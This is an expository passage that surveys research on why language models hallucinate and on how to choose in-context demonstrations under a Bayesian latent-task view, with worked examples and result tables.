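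A related theorem uses the share of training examples that state a fact found nowhere else in the data. This share estimates how many facts the training data miss. If the share is 20%, a calibrated base model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of such questions. With 100 million training examples, the theorem's correction terms lower this guaranteed minimum to about 18%. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved an earlier version without prompts or the option to abstain. Kalai and Vempala note that this version gives no statistical reason for a model to invent references to books and articles, which tend to appear more than once.

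This explanation is compatible with the Bayesian one. A Bayesian who knows nothing about someone's birthday should spread probability almost evenly over the year. That posterior is reasonable, and the falsehood appears only when software samples a date from it.

However, the posterior hallucination rate would miss this error almost completely. Suppose the prompt lists ten people with their birthdays and then asks about an eleventh, whom the model knows nothing about. The demonstrations make the task obvious, but every date remains about equally probable, even after the model imagines five more people. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, the estimated rate would be about 5% at most, although a sampled date is wrong 99.7% of the time. In theory, enough imagined examples would include the eleventh person and fix a date, but the number needed is impractical. A simpler measure, such as how often repeated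 answers disagree, would catch the problem, as it would have with DeepSeek-V3's three dates.

Kalai and colleagues also ask why hallucinations persist after further training. Under ordinary grading, a correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing, so guessing is always at least as good as abstaining. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade this way. Their remedy is to state a confidence target $t$ in the question and subtract $t/(1-t)$ points for a mistake, which makes answering worthwhile only if the model's confidence exceeds $t$. With a target of 0.9, a mistake costs nine points. A model that is 80% sure that the task is doubling would then expect to lose a point by answering:

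$$0.8 \times 1 - 0.2 \times 9 = -1$$

The survey of benchmarks shows that the incentive exists, but not how much hallucination it causes. Measuring that would require training otherwise identical models under the two grading rules.

Further training also affects estimates that rely on token probabilities. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterward. An estimate that works on a base model may therefore fail on the version people use.

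A model's uncertainty may not reveal every fact it invents, even if the model is well trained. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) treats memorising random facts as a storage problem. It argues that a model with limited memory can hallucinate with high confidence even with perfect training and data, because doing so uses the memory most efficiently.

### Information budgets

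Chlon, Karim and Chlon (2025), in *Predictable Compression Failures*, offer a different account, in which a model hallucinates when its prompt supplies too little information to support an answer. They consider yes-or-no judgments. If a model gives the correct outcome a probability of $q$ and the user wants reliability $r$, the required information is the KL divergence between the two:

$$r \ln\frac{r}{q} + (1-r)\ln\frac{1-r}{1-q}$$

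Raising a probability to 0.95 takes 1.99 nats of information if it starts at 0.10 and 3.52 if it starts at 0.02. Their rule is to estimate $q$ from the least favourable order of the evidence, divide the available information by the required amount, and have the model abstain if the ratio is below one.

One experiment kept the prompt at four passages and raised the number of supporting passages from zero to three. Accuracy rose by 45.6 percentage points and hallucinations fell by 17.6. This confirms that relevant evidence reduces errors, which almost any theory would predict. In an audit of 528 questions, the rule reduced hallucinations to nearly zero, and the model refused to answer about 24% of the questions.

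The rule is harder to apply to new questions, because the available information is defined as the KL divergence between a reference distribution and the model's predictions. The reference needs to reflect what the evidence supports, and the rule does not specify how to obtain one. If the reference instead gave the correct answer a probability of 1, which is a natural choice, a model that gave that answer a probability of only 0.02 would have 3.91 nats available and need 3.52, so it would answer under the rule. The 2026 version of *Predictable Compression Failures* makes a narrower claim, limited to questions whose answers can be checked. Its subtitle was originally "Why Language Models Actually Hallucinate" and now refers to yes-or-no decisions on supplied evidence.

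### When the posterior is confidently wrong

Any estimate computed only from a model's outputs cannot identify the questions on which the model is confidently wrong. Suppose a model gives exactly the same probabilities in two worlds, but its most probable answer is right in one and wrong in the other. The estimate is the same in both. It can still be correct on average over many questions if the model is well calibrated.

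Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, looked for errors of this kind in GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models. Each of the 2,925 questions in one set describes a scientist in terms that fit two people, then adds a fact that rules one out. For example, a question might describe a physicist and university teacher who did not formulate special relativity, and offer Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi as answers. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% across eight combinations of model and reasoning setting. Many errors remained even when the model answered separate questions about the relevant facts correctly, so missing knowledge cannot explain them.

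A second set contains 500 everyday choices in which an obvious cue suggests the wrong answer. In the motivating example, the user wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, although the car has to be there. Gemini got 3.6% of the 500 questions wrong, GPT 8.8%, Claude 16.2% and DeepSeek 36.4%.

Hu and colleagues explain both results with a posterior over latent tasks in which a very common association outweighs the decisive fact. Suppose the prior odds favour the common association by 99 to 1. The decisive fact should multiply the odds for the right answer by 1,000, but in the model it multiplies them by only 2. The model then gives the wrong answer a probability of 98%. By the two-task formula, the posterior hallucination rate is $2 \times 0.98 \times 0.02 \approx 0.04$, while the true rate is 0.98.

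Their theorem adds less than it appears to, because it assumes that the prompt does not change the relative probability of the two candidates, which guarantees that the more common association wins. They call this a simplification and accept that a model that has learned to compare the two candidates may avoid the error. They also report only the models' answers, not the probabilities behind them, so the results are consistent with a confidently wrong posterior but do not demonstrate one. A model that was 60% sure of the wrong scientist would make many of the same mistakes, but its uncertainty would be visible in those probabilities.

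By asking the questions separately, a tester may be able to find such errors without knowing the answer. For example, a model contradicts itself if it says that Einstein formulated special relativity and also picks Einstein as the physicist who did not. This works only if the tester can identify the fact that decides the question. It can also fail if the model is wrong about that fact, because its two answers may then agree.

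## How to choose demonstrations with the posterior in mind

The prompt writer chooses which demonstrations the model gets as evidence. If the model updates roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes, a good demonstration is much more probable under the intended task than under the alternatives.

### Typical and informative examples

When a model is deciding between an intended task $T^*$ and a rival $T'$, a demonstration $z$ adds its log-likelihood ratio to the log odds:

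$$\ln\frac{P(z \mid T^*)}{P(z \mid T')}$$

Take the earlier example in which "give the opposite" has a prior of 0.2 and "give a related word" has a prior of 0.8. Suppose that both tasks make the inputs equally probable, and that the answers have these invented probabilities:

| Demonstration | Probability of the answer, opposite | Probability of the answer, related word | Log-likelihood ratio | Posterior for "opposite" |
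|---|---|---|---|---|
| generous -> stingy | 0.40 | 0.01 | 3.69 | 0.91 |
| cold -> hot | 0.90 | 0.30 | 1.10 | 0.43 |
| king -> queen | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.23 |

"Cold -> hot" is the most typical example of an opposite, but "hot" is also an obvious related word. "Generous" has several good opposites, so "stingy" is the least probable of the three answers under the intended task. It is still the most informative, because someone asked for a related word would hardly ever write it.

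Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Prompting Hard?*, found the same effect by searching every short prompt for predictors of coin flips. In one case, the predictor expects a coin that lands heads either 20% or 70% of the time, and the user wants it to predict the 70% coin. The best prompt is all heads, because each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 70% coin by 3.5, while each tail multiplies them by 0.375. Ten heads give odds of about 276,000 to 1, while a typical run of seven heads and three tails gives 339 to 1. The practical gain is tiny, because 339 to 1 already brings the predicted probability of heads to 0.699, against a target of 0.7.

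Ten heads would be a bad prompt for a predictor with a uniform prior over biases, because it would then predict heads with probability 0.92, whereas seven heads and three tails would give 0.67. The best demonstrations depend on which alternatives the model's prior includes, and nobody has a list of these for a commercial language model.

Demonstrations also have to work well together, because the ones that help most individually may all exclude the same rival task. Suppose the intended task has two rivals, A and B, and all three tasks are equally probable at the start. Some demonstrations are 100 times as probable under the intended task as under A, but don't distinguish it from B. Others are ten times as probable under the intended task as under B, but don't distinguish it from A. One demonstration against A raises the intended task's probability to 0.50, and one against B raises it to 0.48.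 Two against A still leave it at 0.50, while one of each raises it to 0.90.

### How much the labels contribute

The log-likelihood ratio of a demonstration with input $x$ and answer $y$ has two parts:

$$\ln\frac{P(x \mid T^*)}{P(x \mid T')} + \ln\frac{P(y \mid x, T^*)}{P(y \mid x, T')}$$

The first part comes from the input alone, and the second from the answer given the input. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) ran the random-answer experiment that the Stanford AI Lab post describes. They tested six language models with up to 175 billion parameters, usually with 16 demonstrations. Random answers from the permitted set lowered performance by an average of 2.6 percentage points on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions. Using random English words as answers lowered it by another 5 to 16 points when the models predicted the answer from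 the input, so the set of permitted answers mattered.

Bayesian inference can explain why demonstrations with wrong labels still help. Suppose the sentiment task gives a film review's correct label a probability of 0.9 and the wrong label 0.1, while a rival task, sorting news by topic, gives each label 0.001. A correct label then multiplies the odds in favour of the sentiment task by 900, and a wrong one still multiplies them by 100.

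This explanation doesn't easily account for results with labels that are always wrong, because such labels favour a task that reverses the sentiment labels. With the same numbers, each wrong label multiplies the odds for the reversed task by nine, so 16 multiply them by about $2 \times 10^{15}$. Yet MetaICL, a small model trained specifically for in-context learning, kept 92% of the benefit of demonstrations on classification tasks when the labels were always wrong. Either its prior on reversed tasks was extraordinarily low or, as seems more likely, it made little use of the labels. A weak model might give the correct label a probability of only 0.6, and 16 wrong labels would then multiply the odds by about 660.

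More capable models should then react more strongly to wrong labels, and Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, found that they do. They measured log loss as well as accuracy and used as many demonstrations as would fit in the prompt. In LLaMa-2-70B, the largest model they tested, random labels raised the log loss on all nine tasks, by 0.04 to 0.80 nats. They suggest that Min and colleagues missed much of the effect by measuring only accuracy, stopping at 16 demonstrations, and using mostly smaller models, some of which performed near chance.

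They also had models identify which of two researchers had written a private message. The models did better than chance and improved with more demonstrations, even though these messages could not have been in their training data. Gao and Gao later found attention heads that copy arbitrary labels from matching demonstrations, which is one way such learning could work.

When labels contradicted what a model had learned in pretraining, performance levelled off before the model fully adopted the new labels. This counts against the Bayesian account, because a Bayesian learner with any positive prior on the new labelling rule would eventually adopt it. The evidence favours demonstrations that use correct labels, especially with capable models, and that include every permitted label.

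### Tokens that stand for a task

To choose demonstrations by their likelihood ratios, one needs a way to represent the task. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Latent Variable Models*, learned such a representation with a small model:

1. Add ten new tokens to the model's vocabulary for each of several tasks. Train only these tokens' embeddings, so that putting them before an input helps the model to predict the answer. (For some tasks, the model predicted the input from the answer instead.)

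2. Show the model one candidate demonstration at a time, and measure how probable it makes the intended task's tokens as the next text. Divide by the sum of this probability over all the tasks.

3. Choose the candidates with the highest scores and use them as demonstrations for larger models.

With equal priors, the score in step 2 estimates the posterior for the intended task after one demonstration, so it applies the likelihood-ratio principle. But the only alternatives are the other tasks used in training, so an example can score well because it looks like a film review, even if it doesn't show which rule assigns the labels.

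In the main experiment, the researchers used GPT2-large to choose four demonstrations from 100 candidates for each of eight datasets, which covered sentiment, grammatical acceptability, topics, emotions and hate speech. Across eight GPT-2 and GPT-3 models, these demonstrations improved accuracy over random ones by an average of 12.5% in relative terms. They also beat those chosen by a standard method that picks the examples most similar to each question. The advantage over random demonstrations vanished when the researchers replaced the learned tokens with random ones, so the learned tokens must have carried useful information about the task.

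They also tried 200 mathematics questions from GSM8K. The accuracies of four models, in percent, were:

| How the demonstrations were chosen | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.4 | 17.0 | 50.2 | 76.5 |
| By similarity to the question | 13.1 | 18.3 | 53.5 | 78.1 |
| With task tokens, by GPT2-XL | 15.9 | 20.5 | 52.9 | 80.4 |
| With task tokens, by Llama 2 7B | 19.3 | 21.6 | 54.3 | 81.2 |

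The advantage over similar examples is clearest for the smallest model. For Llama 2 70B it is at most 0.8 points, far too small to measure with 200 questions.

Wang and colleagues see these gains as support for the idea that language models infer a latent task. The support is indirect, since a small model could be good at spotting clear examples even if the larger model did not update in a Bayesian way. The ranking is also only approximately Bayesian. It scores a set as if the demonstrations were independent, but they are independent only once the task is known, just as flips of a coin are independent only once its bias is known. In the example with rivals A and B, the formula behind the ranking gives 0.74 for two demonstrations against A, where the correct posterior is 0.50, and 0.71 for one against each rival, where it is 0.90. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some demonstrations work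 better together than alone, but say that searching all combinations would take too much computation.

### From four demonstrations to 128

This weakness may matter more as prompts grow. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching*, tested the ranking with up to 128 demonstrations on nine datasets. All the methods in their main comparison choose one fixed set for each task. With 128 demonstrations, the average scores, in percent, were:

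| How the demonstrations were chosen | Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 54.0 | 53.2 |
| By the ranking of Wang and colleagues | 51.0 | 41.8 |
| From different clusters of similar texts | 55.7 | 53.9 |
| Best of five random sets | 55.6 | 54.6 |
| By gradient matching | 58.9 | 58.1 |

The ranking did worse than random choice because the demonstrations it chose lacked variety. On film reviews with five possible ratings, it tended to choose only examples labelled "OK". On HellaSwag, where the four answer letters are equally common, one set of 128 demonstrations contained 8 As, no Bs, 45 Cs and 75 Ds. The four-demonstration sets in the original paper usually had balanced labels, but they came from 100 candidates rather than up to 50,000.

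The likelihood-ratio principle itself gives a reason to avoid these sets. A prompt in which every answer is "OK" is also evidence for a task whose answer is always "OK", which was not among the alternatives. If the rating task gives each correct "OK" a probability of 0.6 and the constant task gives it 1, four such demonstrations multiply the odds in favour of the constant task by 7.7, and 128 multiply them by more than $10^{28}$. This may explain why the ranking helped in short prompts and failed in long ones, but the experiment does not test this explanation.

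Zhang and colleagues propose gradient matching. It trains task tokens on a small model, as Wang and colleagues did, then records the direction in which each example would change them. It chooses a set of examples whose average direction is close to that of the whole training set. So the best method in this comparison uses the task tokens but not the posterior ranking. It beat random choice by 1.3 to 2.3 points on five commercial models and by 4.9 points on Qwen2.5-72B, though two of the nine datasets account for about 3.4 of those 4.9 points.

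The choice of demonstrations mattered less with 1,024 of them than with 128. On one task, which involved turning requests into a formal language, gradient matching beat random choice by 1.9 points with 128 demonstrations and by 0.15 with 1,024. Using 1,024 random demonstrations instead of 128 raised the score from 38.2% to 52.7%, so adding demonstrations helped far more than choosing them carefully. But the longer prompts lowered the score on two of the four tasks tested.

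### Optimising the posterior directly

Another approach is to work out which latent tasks would produce the desired output, then find a prompt that shifts the posterior towards them. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* does this for transformers trained on sequences of 0s and 1s. In the simpler version, the sequences are exchangeable, so each latent task is just a probability $p$ of producing a 1, and only the number of 1s in the prompt matters. The method has four steps:

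1. Sample the transformer's implied prior over $p$ as Aswadi and colleagues did, here from the share of 1s in each of 5,000 long sequences.

2. Choose a goal, such as a certain frequency of 1s in the next four symbols, and calculate how well each sampled task meets it.

3. Describe a prompt of length $m$ by its intended share of 1s, $\alpha$, and weight each task by the average probability it gives to such prompts, $[\alpha p + (1-\alpha)(1-p)]^m$.

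4. Adjust $\alpha$ until the weight is concentrated on tasks that meet the goal, then round the result to an actual prompt.

The method runs the transformer only in the first step, so it can reuse the same samples for many goals. A second version handles sources in which each symbol depends on the one before it.

The posterior method had mixed results against a search that repeatedly changes individual symbols, guided by gradients through the transformer. On exchangeable sequences with six-symbol prompts, both methods found the best prompt for imitating a target source. On sequences in which each symbol depends on the one before, the posterior method was much better at imitating the target, with prompts of both 6 and 50 symbols. But when the goal was to produce balanced brackets (0 for an opening bracket, 1 for a closing one) from a 50-symbol prompt, the search succeeded 61% of the time and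 the posterior method about 2%.

These transformers were trained on data for which the Bayesian model is nearly correct. According to the paper, real transformers are likely to satisfy the assumption only loosely at best. The results therefore show that a known posterior can guide a search for prompts, but they don't show that the method would work on a language model.

### Choosing examples that resemble the question

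The most common alternative to the posterior view is retrieval. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents* (2025) describes the standard form, which ranks all available examples by how similar their inputs are to the question and uses the top few. This method does not use latent tasks or the examples' answers.

The demonstration most similar to the question may not be the most informative. If the question is "3 ->" and the task could be doubling or squaring, the nearby example "2 -> 4" fits both perfectly, so its log-likelihood ratio is zero. The more distant example "10 -> 20" fits only doubling. Retrieval can also pick examples that each look relevant but together omit something the answer needs, so some researchers choose sets that cover all the necessary reasoning patterns.

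Liu, Tang and Huang (2026), in *A Theoretical Interpretation of In-Context Learning via Probabilistic Modeling*, calculate when similarity should help. They assume that the model estimates the task's parameters by maximum likelihood, which uses no prior. For a broad class of distributions and a large number of demonstrations $n$, the expected KL divergence between the correct answer distribution and the model's is about

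$$\frac{1}{2n}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(J_Q\,\bar{J}^{-1}\big)$$

$J$ is the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how strongly the answer probabilities respond to small changes in the parameters. $J_Q$ is its value for the question, and $\bar{J}$ is its average over the demonstrations. If a rival task differs from the intended one by a small parameter change $\delta$, the expected log-likelihood ratio of one demonstration is about $\tfrac12\delta^{\top}J\delta$. Fisher information therefore extends the likelihood-ratio principle to rival tasks that are almost identical to the intended one.

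Suppose there are two parameters, and the question has Fisher information of 4 for the first and 1 for the second. Demonstrations with the same values give an error of $1/n$. Demonstrations with the values swapped give about $2.1/n$, so the model needs roughly twice as many to reach the same error. This supports choosing demonstrations that are similar to the question in Fisher information, which may differ considerably between texts with similar wording.

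The result also requires a limit on the total information in the demonstrations. Without one, demonstrations with a value of 8 for both parameters reduce the error to about $0.31/n$, even though they resemble the question less. Liu and colleagues think the case without a limit offers little theoretical insight, but it matters to someone choosing demonstrations because it favours the most informative examples over the most similar. They do not test the theory on a language model.

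Retrieval has practical advantages that this theory leaves out. A similar example may contain a fact or a solution step needed for the question, and no one has to list the rival tasks. The main drawback is the extra computation, because the prompt changes with every question and the software cannot reuse its earlier work. Zhang and colleagues combined the two approaches by adding four retrieved examples to a fixed set of 128, which improved results on most datasets.

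Other methods learn from results without any theory of the task. *Easier to Judge than to Find* (2026) trains a predictor of whether a set of demonstrations will work for a question, then samples sets until the predictor accepts one. Methods like this, and the success of gradient matching, suggest that the posterior view has so far been more useful for explaining good demonstrations than for finding them. It improves on simpler methods most clearly with four demonstrations and models from 2023 or earlier.

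### Whether selection still matters in 2026

Changing the demonstrations still affects newer models, but usually by only a few percentage points. In the experiments that compared reordering demonstrations with replacing them, the standard deviation of accuracy across sets was about 2 points for GPT-5 Nano and up to 3.9 for the older Llama 3 8B, and part of this is noise. There is little direct evidence on the strongest 2026 models. Researchers are still working on how to select demonstrations, and *Can Jev Improve Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning?* (2026) notes that trained selectors are expensive and need retraining for different tasks or models.

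A good instruction may also make demonstrations less important. Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, treat a task description as a prior and measure its value as the number of demonstrations that would reduce the error equally. In one calculation, the task has five unknown coefficients, and the description is about as precise as 100 demonstrations. For an ideal Bayesian, its value is:

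| Chance that the description is about the right task | Value with no demonstrations | Value after 100 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 106 | 103 |
| 90% | 4.7 | 83.5 |

A small chance that the description is wrong removes most of its value at first, because nothing in the prompt indicates whether it is correct. Demonstrations restore that value by providing evidence to check the description against.

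Nguyen and colleagues then asked language models to predict the next number in a list, given a description worth about 35 demonstrations to a Bayesian. Without reasoning, every model got less than a third of that value. With reasoning, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemma 4 31B got the full value. When the prompt stated a 10% chance that the description was wrong, its value to a Bayesian fell to 5 demonstrations. GPT-6 Sol and Opus 4.6 again matched the Bayesian with reasoning, but without it they got only about 1 demonstration's worth from the description.

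These are synthetic number problems with the uncertainties stated in the prompt, so ordinary instructions may work less well. Still, the results suggest that the choice of demonstrations matters most when a task is hard to describe or the instruction might be wrong. When the instruction might be wrong, the most useful demonstrations are ones that would be improbable if it were. For example, if the instruction is to double the number but the user might have meant to square it, "10 -> 20" is useful because squaring would give 100.
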